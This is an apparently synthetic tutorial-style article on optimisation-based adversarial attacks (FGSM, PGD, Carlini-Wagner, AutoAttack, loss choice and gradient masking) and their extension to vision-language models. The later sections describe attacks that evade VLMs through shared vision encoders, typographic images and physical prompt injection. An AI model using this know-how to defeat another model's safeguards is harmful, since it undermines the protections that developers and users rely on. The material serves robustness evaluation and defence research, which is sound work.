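# Optimisation-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers and their use as baselines for multimodal models

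## Adversarial images and what an attack measures

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker chose in advance. With images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An optimisation-based attack searches for such a change. It starts from an ordinary image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output, adjusts the pixels accordingly, and usually repeats these steps. Researchers developed these attacks against image classifiers, where they became the standard test of robustness. They now also run them on vision-language models, which take images and text together.

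Papers usually report the result of an attack as a single percentage. To interpret it, readers need to know what a classifier computes, what the attacker is allowed to do, and which images are included in the percentage.

### What an image classifier computes

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image has three for each pixel, the red, green and blue intensities. A typical file stores these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and attack papers often rescale them to between 0 and 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list x of 150,528 numbers.

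The classifier turns x into one raw score per class, called a logit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the logits as Z(x) and the whole classifier as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)). The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The label is the class with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit.

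A loss is a number that measures how far the output lies from a chosen answer. If that answer is the correct label, the loss is large when the correct class has a low probability. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas an attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Both use a gradient. An attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is another list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding value in the image increases.

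A rough calculation shows why this is effective. Suppose every entry of the gradient has size 0.001, so no single input value matters much. Shifting every input value by 0.03 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 4.5, if the network is roughly linear over that distance. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the loss by about 0.01.

### The discovery

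Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a nearby image that the network labelled wrongly. They were testing an assumption that most people in the field would have accepted, that a change too small to affect what a picture shows should not affect its label. In their best-known demonstration, they slightly altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, an influential classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet labelled all the altered versions "ostrich".

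Random noise does not have this effect. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still labelled about half correctly. It labelled none correctly after adversarial changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation.

They also tested images made for one network on other networks, and found that the errors transferred partially and unevenly. Images made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time on a network with layers of 100 units, while images made for the smaller network caused errors on the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors on either. These tests were the origin of the transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises an image on one model and then tries it on another.

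Security researchers had separately found similar attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used gradients to make a classifier mistake a handwritten "3" for a "7", then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. In the PDF attacks, the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who knew the detector's type and features, but had neither the trained model nor its training data, did only slightly worse after training a substitute on 100 sample files labelled by the real detector.

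### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label that the attacker chose. The difference is large when there are many similar classes: Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, note that an image of one breed of dog may simply end up labelled as another breed. Targeted results depend in turn on the choice of target, which is why Carlini and Wagner report three versions, with a random target, the easiest one and the hardest one. (Biggio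 and Roli use "error-generic" and "error-specific" for this distinction and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples, so older security papers need some care.)

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses at most the target's outputs. Black-box attackers range from one who can submit thousands of images and read the probabilities to one who gets a single attempt without feedback. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises papers for using the same terms for different threat models, so it is safer to state exactly what the attacker has. For testing a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

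### Three distances, and what 8/255 means

Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Write the altered image as x + δ, where the perturbation δ is the list of changes. The usual limits measure δ in one of three ways:

- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ from the original.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change: square every entry of δ, add the squares up, take the square root.
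- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum allowed value of the chosen distance. A common choice for colour photographs is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is 8 steps on the stored scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of that range. If a pixel's red value is 100, the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is 3, the range is 0 to 11, because pixel values cannot go below zero. The same budget applies separately to the red, green and blue values of every pixel in the image.

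The three distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2 and an ℓ0 distance of 50,176. Turning a single black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ distance of 1, some thirty times larger, but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, seven times smaller.

Papers also report perturbation sizes in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Some give a budget of 8/255 as 8, using the stored pixel scale of 0 to 255. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so a distortion of 0.058 on their 28 by 28 digits is an ordinary ℓ2 distance of about 1.6.

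Carlini and Wagner say that no distance is a perfect measure of perceived similarity, and Carlini and colleagues call the whole family of threat models based on such distances highly limited. They defend it on the grounds that the limits are precise enough to test against, and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. But a model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail when someone rotates the image.

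### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, we would know the stricter quantity defined in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), which is the share that stays correct under every perturbation within the budget. An attack tries only the perturbations along one or more search paths, so its result covers only those.

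Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack finds adversarial versions of 500 of those 940. The measured robust accuracy is 44%. This is an upper bound, because the 500 adversarial images are failures that anyone can check. The true figure could easily be lower, because the attack may have missed adversarial versions of any of the remaining 440 images. Formal verification gives a lower bound. If it proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of 210 of the correctly labelled images, true robust accuracy is somewhere between 21% and 44%.

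The gap matters more because robustness is hard to prove. Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe exact verification as often computationally intractable even for modest networks, and a proof covers only the images it was run on. In practice, most robustness figures are upper bounds from attacks, and a weaker attack can give a looser bound.

These upper bounds can be far from the true value. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack*, two attacks on the same digit classifier gave upper bounds more than 22 percentage points apart. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network to resist attack, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. Biggio and colleagues had already met the same problem with PDF malware detectors. Their neural-network detectors at first looked much more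 robust than the others, but only because the gradient was close to zero around many malicious files, so the search stopped almost where it began. When they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it found ways past those detectors too.

(Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving an "upper bound" on the damage, which sounds like the reverse. They mean the worst case over what an attacker might know. A better search by an attacker with the same knowledge can still do more damage.)

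Attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, needs a stated denominator. In the example above, the attack broke 500 of the 940 images that the classifier initially labelled correctly, which is 53%. Akhtar and Mian define a "fooling rate" as the share of all images whose label changes. If the attack also changed the labels of 40 of the 60 images that were initially wrong, that rate is 54%. The share of all images with a wrong label after the attack, including those 60, is 56%. These rates are close only because the classifier was accurate. For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, counting initial errors as successes would give a success rate of 40% even if the attack changed no labels.

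A baseline attack is a known attack, run under stated conditions, with which other results can be compared. Carlini and Wagner offered theirs as a minimum check on defences. A defence that fails it can be rejected, while one that passes should next be tested with an adaptive attack, which is redesigned using knowledge of that defence. A baseline also helps researchers judge new attacks. A 60% success rate for a new attack is impressive if the standard pixel attack manages 20% on the same inputs, but much less so if it manages 95%.

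### Two kinds of model that take images and text

Vision-language models come in many designs, but two are enough to follow how the classifier attack carries over.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. One network, the image encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and another, the text encoder, does the same for the text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768, to give each true pair a high score and every mismatched pair in the batch a low one.

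To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", scores the image's similarity to each one, multiplies the scores by a constant and applies the softmax. The scaled similarities are logits and the text embeddings act as the last layer's weights, so everything above about gradients and budgets applies unchanged. Radford and colleagues capped the constant at 100, and at that value a gap of 0.05 between two cosine similarities makes one label about 150 times as probable as the other. Unlike with an ordinary classifier, the person running the test writes the list of labels, so whether an altered image counts as a successful attack can depend on that list.

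The other design feeds image features into a language model, which writes text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into a visual encoder, a language model, and a fusion mechanism that joins them. LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple example. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and a single matrix, W, converts each vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model). The language model takes these vectors alongside the embedded words of the question and produces an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each step from pixels to that probability is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can still compute a gradient for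 every pixel. But there is no longer a fixed list of labels, so someone has to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues kept the image encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so anyone who downloads the same public CLIP encoder has the exact component that encodes LLaVA's images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) relies on this kind of access. The attacker uses the vision encoder's weights to make adversarial images, which can then be used against any system with the same encoder. The paper calls its threat model white-box, but it is closer to a transfer attack with respect to the language model, which the attacker never needs to access.

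### What the attacker can reach

An image classifier takes one input, while a conversation with LLaVA includes the developer's system message, the user's text, the image and the earlier turns. Other systems also take retrieved documents, audio or video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) therefore extends the notation to give each type of input its own perturbation and its own budget.

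The classifier attack already covers changes to pixels. An attacker can also change the user's text, but *GhostPrompt* (2026) reports that existing text attacks on vision-language models produce prompts whose success depends on the particular image used during the search. It alternates between finding images on which the prompt fails and revising the prompt to work on those too. In a typographic attack, the attacker puts readable words inside the picture, on a sign or a sheet of paper. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one earlier method, SceneTAP, that fits the wording, font and placement to the scene so that the text still works after someone prints it and photographs it again. Such an attacker may have access only to something that a camera will pass, not to the digital image.

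The attacker's role determines which of these components they can control. A user trying to get around a model's restrictions controls both the question and the image. A stranger who posts an image online controls its pixels and any words in it, but not the question someone else later asks about it.

Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal language models. Of these, 58 cover attacks on image or video inputs. Only 16 assume white-box access, the usual setting for testing a classifier, while 36 assume black-box access.

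## Stating the attack as an optimisation problem

An attack has to produce a wrong output with a small change to the image, but an optimiser can only raise or lower one quantity. Researchers therefore either require a wrong output and minimise the change, or limit the size of the change and make the output as wrong as possible.

### Smallest change or fixed budget

For a targeted attack, the smallest-change problem is:

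minimise D(x, x + δ), such that C(x + δ) = t and every value in x + δ is between 0 and 1.

D is the chosen distance, C(x) is the label the classifier gives x, and t is the attacker's target label. An untargeted attack replaces the first condition with C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted problem in this form, with ℓ2 as the distance.

The fixed-budget problem, for an untargeted attack, is:

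maximise L(x + δ, y), such that D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε and every value in x + δ is between 0 and 1.

The formulation does not specify the loss L. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives two common options, cross-entropy and a loss based on the margin between logits.

If the threat model already specifies a budget, the fixed-budget version is the natural choice, since the evaluation only measures whether the attack succeeds on each image within that budget. The usual solver is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and, after each one, projects the image back into the set allowed by the budget.

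The smallest-change version is more useful when nobody has settled on a budget, or when comparing two models at several budgets. Suppose a test set has five images, all correctly labelled, and the attack finds adversarial versions at ℓ∞ distances of 1, 3, 5, 9 and 12 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. That single run shows that robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 2/255, 60% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, whereas PGD would need a separate run for each budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, cite this as a clear advantage of their smallest-change attack, FAB.

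Smallest-change attacks return images that only just cross the boundary between two labels, so a slight disturbance can restore the correct label. This is a problem against classifiers with a random component, whose output varies from run to run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one such classifier at a budget of 8/255. FAB, a smallest-change attack, left robust accuracy at 63.07%, while a fixed-budget attack reduced it to 11.69%.

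Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice for large networks. Croce and Hein note that the smallest-change problem is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier. The smallest distance an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum, just as measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Replacing the condition with a penalty

The condition C(x + δ) = t is awkward for an optimiser because a label has no useful gradient. It stays the same while the image changes, then jumps. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

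minimise c·|δ| + loss(x + δ, t), with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how much a unit of distance counts against a unit of loss, and finding a good value takes several attempts.

Suppose the attack minimises c × distance + loss and has only three images to choose from. Image A is at distance 1 with a loss of 3, and keeps its original label. B is at distance 2 with a loss of 0.5, and C is at distance 4 with a loss of 0.1; both get the target label. With c = 3, the totals for A, B and C are 6, 6.5 and 12.1, so the optimiser picks A and the attack fails. With c = 1, they are 4, 2.5 and 4.1, so it picks B and the attack succeeds. With c = 0.1, they are 3.1, 0.7 and 0.5, so it picks C, which also succeeds but at twice the distance of B.

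In this form, the best c is the largest one for which the attack still succeeds. The paper describes a search for the minimum c, which looks like a slip, since a smaller c penalises distance less. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the answer is approximate.

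Carlini and Wagner changed the second term. They looked for a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds, so that C(x + δ) = t and f(x + δ) ≤ 0 mean the same thing. Their problem is:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1.

Several of Carlini and Wagner's functions stop at zero once the attack succeeds, so from then on the optimiser can lower the total only by reducing the distance. Cross-entropy, by contrast, can keep falling even after the label has changed.

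The constant now multiplies the attack term, so the best c is usually the smallest one that succeeds. Anyone comparing values of c between papers has to check which term it multiplies. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 with their best objective. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of that given by the best c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Their attack finds c by a modified binary search, which is one reason the attack is slow.

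### Keeping the result a valid image

Many optimisers have no built-in way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three workarounds.

The simplest way to keep pixel values within the valid range is to clip them after each step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, although the PGD attack also keeps the perturbation within a budget ε. Clipping can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image without updating the optimiser's state.

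Another option is to clip inside the objective and let the optimiser's own variable go out of range. This avoids the problem with momentum but creates flat spots. If the variable for one pixel drifts up to 1.3, the classifier's input is clipped to 1.0, and it stays at 1.0 if the variable moves to 1.29. The gradient of f for that pixel is therefore zero, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow even when a lower value would help.

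Their third method is a change of variables. Instead of searching over δ, the optimiser searches over a new list w, with

δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) − x.

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and no clipping is needed. The gradient shrinks near the ends of the range but does not cut off abruptly. A small change in w changes a mid-grey value of 0.5 by half as much, and a nearly white value of 0.99 by about 0.02 times as much. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than a half.

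All three methods treat pixel values as continuous, but an image file stores only 256 levels. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest level. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. This matters little for an attack with a budget of 0.1, but theirs often makes much smaller changes. In an extreme case, they fooled an ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. When rounding undoes an attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed in their tests. They measure success only on the rounded images, which is good practice for any evaluation.

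Rounding can also make an attack exceed the budget. Some papers write 8/255 as 0.031, which is 7.9 levels. An attack that uses all of that budget and then rounds to the nearest level can change a pixel by 8 levels, slightly more than the stated limit.

### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f with each of the three methods for keeping pixels valid. The table gives their results for the change of variables, on handwritten digits with a random target label. The distance is the mean ℓ2 distance of the successful attacks only.

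| Objective | What the attack has to achieve | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Bring the target's cross-entropy below a constant | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | Raise the target's probability to the highest of the others | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | The same as f2, with a smooth curve in place of a sharp corner | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | Raise the target's probability to 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | The same as f4, measured by the logarithm of the probability | 100% | 3.58 |
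| f6 | Raise the target's logit to the highest of the others | 100% | 3.47 |
| f7 | The same as f6, with a smooth curve in place of a sharp corner | 100% | 3.53 |

The mean distance is lowest for f2, but the mean includes only successful attempts, and f2 failed on more than half, probably the harder ones. Mean distances are only comparable between attacks that succeed on the same images.

Carlini and Wagner chose f6, the gap between logits. The method for keeping pixels valid mattered less than this choice. With f6, clipping after each step gave the smallest mean distance, 3.41, compared with 3.47 for the change of variables and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

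They say that the best and worst objectives differ in quality by a factor of three, and that cross-entropy is the worst. Their table does not support the claim about cross-entropy. Cross-entropy (f1) succeeded every time, with distances 20% to 27% greater than those of f6 for random targets, while f2, f3 and f4 often failed.

They attribute the differences to the gradient of f, which changes so much during the search that no single c suits all of it. At the start, any step away from the original image adds to the distance term, so a step is worthwhile only if it reduces c·f by more. This requires c to exceed 1 divided by the gradient of f. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the original image, so c has to be about a million for the search to begin. At the closest adversarial example, the gradient is about ½. With the same c, the attack term now outweighs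 the distance term by several hundred thousand to one, so the optimiser moves towards the target label almost regardless of distance.

A loss based on logits avoids this problem. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. Its gradient is similar at both ends, so one value of c can work throughout.

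This explanation fits f4, which uses the raw probability. Carlini and Wagner extend it to cross-entropy, where the algebra is different. Cross-entropy for the target is −log p, where p is the target's probability, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is p − 1. At the start of a targeted attack p is close to 0, so the derivative is close to −1. It shrinks towards 0 only as p approaches 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows this in targeted attacks, where the lead of the target's logit grows quickly and then stalls. The stall hardly matters if the attacker only needs the label to change, but it may matter in a transfer attack, where a larger lead could help the image fool a second model.

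Errors in two of the printed formulas add to the doubt. The formula for f1 has the wrong sign, so minimising it would push the image away from the target, and the formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number. With the obvious correction, f5 is cross-entropy minus a constant, and it came within about 3% of f6 in the table. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using logits rather than raw probabilities, but weak evidence against cross-entropy in targeted attacks. Cross-entropy has a more serious problem in untargeted attacks, where the probability of the correct class is often close to 1 at the start.

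### Three losses on the same logits

Three losses are common in fixed-budget attacks. For an untargeted attack, all three should go up.

- Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is now the softmax probability of the correct class.
- The margin loss, or CW loss, is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.
- The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

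The name "CW" can refer to two different attacks. The C&W attack solves the smallest-change problem, while the "CW" column in a table of PGD results usually refers to a fixed-budget attack that uses the C&W margin loss.

Suppose a classifier with four classes gives logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Its softmax probability is 0.862, so cross-entropy is −log 0.862, or 0.149. The margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The gap between the highest and third-highest logits is 5 − 1 = 4, so the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5.

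Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier gives the same label for every possible image. It is exactly as robust as before. The losses, however, respond very differently:

| Logits | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.323 | 1.130 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.862 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
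| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |

The denominator of the DLR loss also steers the search towards images in which the top two logits are close together and the third is much lower, as happens just before the label changes. The loss requires at least three classes, and its targeted version, which also uses the fourth-highest logit, requires four, so neither works for a test with two possible answers.

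### How large logits hide the gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The correct class has weight p − 1, where p is its predicted probability, and each wrong class is weighted by its own probability. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the correct class first, the weights are −0.138, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. Following this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the others, mainly the runner-up.

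With logits of 50, 30, 10 and 0, the first two weights shrink to about −0.000000002 and 0.000000002, and the others are far smaller. Attacks with an ℓ∞ budget usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic such small weights would often be harmless. However, the usual 32-bit number format cannot distinguish 0.999999998 from 1, so the computed weight of the correct class is exactly zero. The attack can still raise the runner-up's logit, but the gradient no longer contains any information about how to lower the correct one.

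Multiplying the original logits by 100 instead gives the runner-up a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is below the smallest positive number the format can hold, so it becomes zero as well. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack makes no progress. In a 16-bit format, multiplying the logits by 10 is enough to cause this.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow as key reasons why attacks with cross-entropy overestimate robustness. They rewrite the gradient to isolate the part that matters most to an untargeted attack, which is the gradient of the gap between the top two logits. Cross-entropy multiplies this term by 1 − p, so it shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident.

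Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit size on a published defence, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues (CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes). They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, then repeated the attack after dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work. The division does not change the predicted labels, so it cannot have made the classifier less robust, and the classifier had only appeared robust because of the arithmetic in the attack.

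The classifier is 81.30% accurate on unaltered images. PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 78.94% for every step size tested. The same kind of attack with the margin loss reduced it to about 40%, so the consistent cross-entropy result greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

Logits can grow large even when nobody intends to hide the gradient. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) attributes this to the growth of a network's weights, and proposes a term based on the cosine of an angle, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the weights are. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant during training, which tends to make the network produce large ones.

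### Ways round the problem

The margin loss does not use the softmax. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes its gradient ten times larger, which has no effect on an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. In the smallest-change problem, a tenfold increase in f has the same effect as a tenfold increase in c, so the search for c compensates. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still hide the gradient of the margin loss in principle. The DLR loss removes this dependence on scale.

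FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits, and it doesn't use a loss. It estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by dividing the difference between their logits by the size of the gradient of that difference. Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both numbers by 10, so the estimate stays the same. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same adversarial image after any such rescaling. On the Atzmon classifier, a targeted version of FAB reached 40.73%, close to the result with the margin loss.

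Another approach keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits first. A loss called MIFPE divides them by the gap between the top two. Logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and so do logits of 50, 30, 10 and 0, so cross-entropy is 0.461 in both cases. The software must treat the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the top two rescaled logits would always differ by exactly 1, and the gradient would carry no information about how to bring them closer. Yu and colleagues (2025) replace the division with a scaling factor derived from an analysis of rounding errors. In their own tests on digits and small photographs, the new loss beat cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE.

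Dividing the logits by too large a number brings them close to zero. The softmax then gives every class a similar probability, and the loss barely changes from one step to the next. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attack and found that two had logits close to zero.

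The worked example suggests a further reason. With the logits scaled down to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the weights in the cross-entropy gradient are −0.677, 0.264, 0.217 and 0.196. The runner-up gets only 39% of the total positive weight, compared with 84% at the original scale, so more of the gradient goes towards classes that are much harder to reach. Rescaling the logits before computing cross-entropy cut measured robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29% for Jin and Rinard's classifier, one of the two with small logits.

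### How much the choice of loss matters

On most classifiers, the choice of loss makes little difference. Schwinn and colleagues ran the same attack with each loss on 19 classifiers. On 16 of them, cross-entropy came within 3.6 percentage points of the better of the margin and DLR losses, and on four of those it beat both. The gaps on the other three were much larger. One of these, a classifier by Mustafa and colleagues with unusually large logits, had 19.12% accuracy under cross-entropy but 0.10% under the margin loss. Schwinn and colleagues' own loss, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to them, gave the lowest accuracy on every classifier. Its largest lead over the next best loss was 13.8 points.

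Croce and Hein found a similar pattern on 43 classifiers with ℓ∞ budgets. With the version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% using cross-entropy, 50.42% using the margin loss and 50.47% using DLR. Although these averages differ by less than five points, the choice of loss sometimes made an attack fail completely. On one classifier, their improved version of PGD left robust accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with a targeted DLR loss. On six classifiers with ℓ2 budgets, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

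Croce and Hein prefer DLR to the margin loss because its failures are less severe. The margin loss's best result on each classifier was up to 21 points worse than DLR's best and never more than 5 points better. But DLR is sensitive to other settings. On the Atzmon classifier, PGD with small steps left 57.45% robust accuracy with DLR and 40.37% with the margin loss, even though DLR is meant to solve the problem of large logits. Cross-entropy gave the best results on the classifiers with a random component. Relying on a single loss to measure robustness is therefore risky, and Croce and Hein use both cross-entropy and DLR in AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks.

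## Solving the problem, from one gradient step to an automatic ensemble

Once the loss and budget are chosen, an attack still needs a rule for changing the image. The simplest rule is to take a single step. AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 steps, then tries 5,000 more images without using gradients.

A gradient step takes one forward pass, which runs an image through the network to get the logits, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value. Counting gradient steps is a fairer way to compare attacks than timing them, because run time depends heavily on the implementation. Carlini and Wagner made one of their attacks 10 to 100 times faster just by running hundreds of copies in parallel, and they declined to publish exact timings for that reason.

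### A three-pixel classifier

An example image has three grey pixels, each with the value 0.5, and a linear classifier gives it one of two labels. The classifier's margin is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5, and the label is correct as long as the margin is positive. For this image the margin is 0.25.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best attack lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, which gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The margin falls by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35, to −0.10, and the label flips. The attack depends only on the sign of each weight. The third pixel has a quarter of the first one's weight, but the attack still changes it by the full 0.1 because each pixel has its own allowance.

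A budget of ε lowers the margin by 3.5ε, where 3.5 is the sum of the absolute weights. The smallest budget that flips the label is therefore 0.25/3.5, or about 0.071.

With ℓ2, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weights, 2.29, so the smallest distance is 0.109. The pixels now move in proportion to their weights, by −0.095, +0.048 and −0.024, so most of the change is in the first pixel. With ℓ0, changing one pixel is enough, since lowering the first by slightly more than 0.125 flips the label.

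### Optimised noise and random noise

Suppose the linear classifier has 150,528 inputs, as for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Under a budget of 8/255, an attacker who matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by about 47. Choosing the signs at random typically shifts it by about 0.12.

The ratio between the two is 388, the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the budget. Random signs would shift the score by 47 only if every input value moved by about 12 times the full range from black to white.

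Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If the weights have average size m and there are n inputs, the attack shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε.

Training with random noise gave little or no protection to a digit classifier that had mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial images. The error rate was 86.2% after training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% with noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε. Training on adversarial images instead cut the error rate to 17.9%.

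### FGSM: one step

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but close to a given image the gradient of the loss does the same job. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, moves every input value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

For a targeted attack, replace y with the target label and the plus sign with a minus.

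FGSM gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier with two labels if limits on pixel values are ignored. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is only an approximation for a deep network, but it still produced the 89.4% error rate above on a network with hidden layers at the same budget. That network assigned an average probability of 97.6% to its wrong answers.

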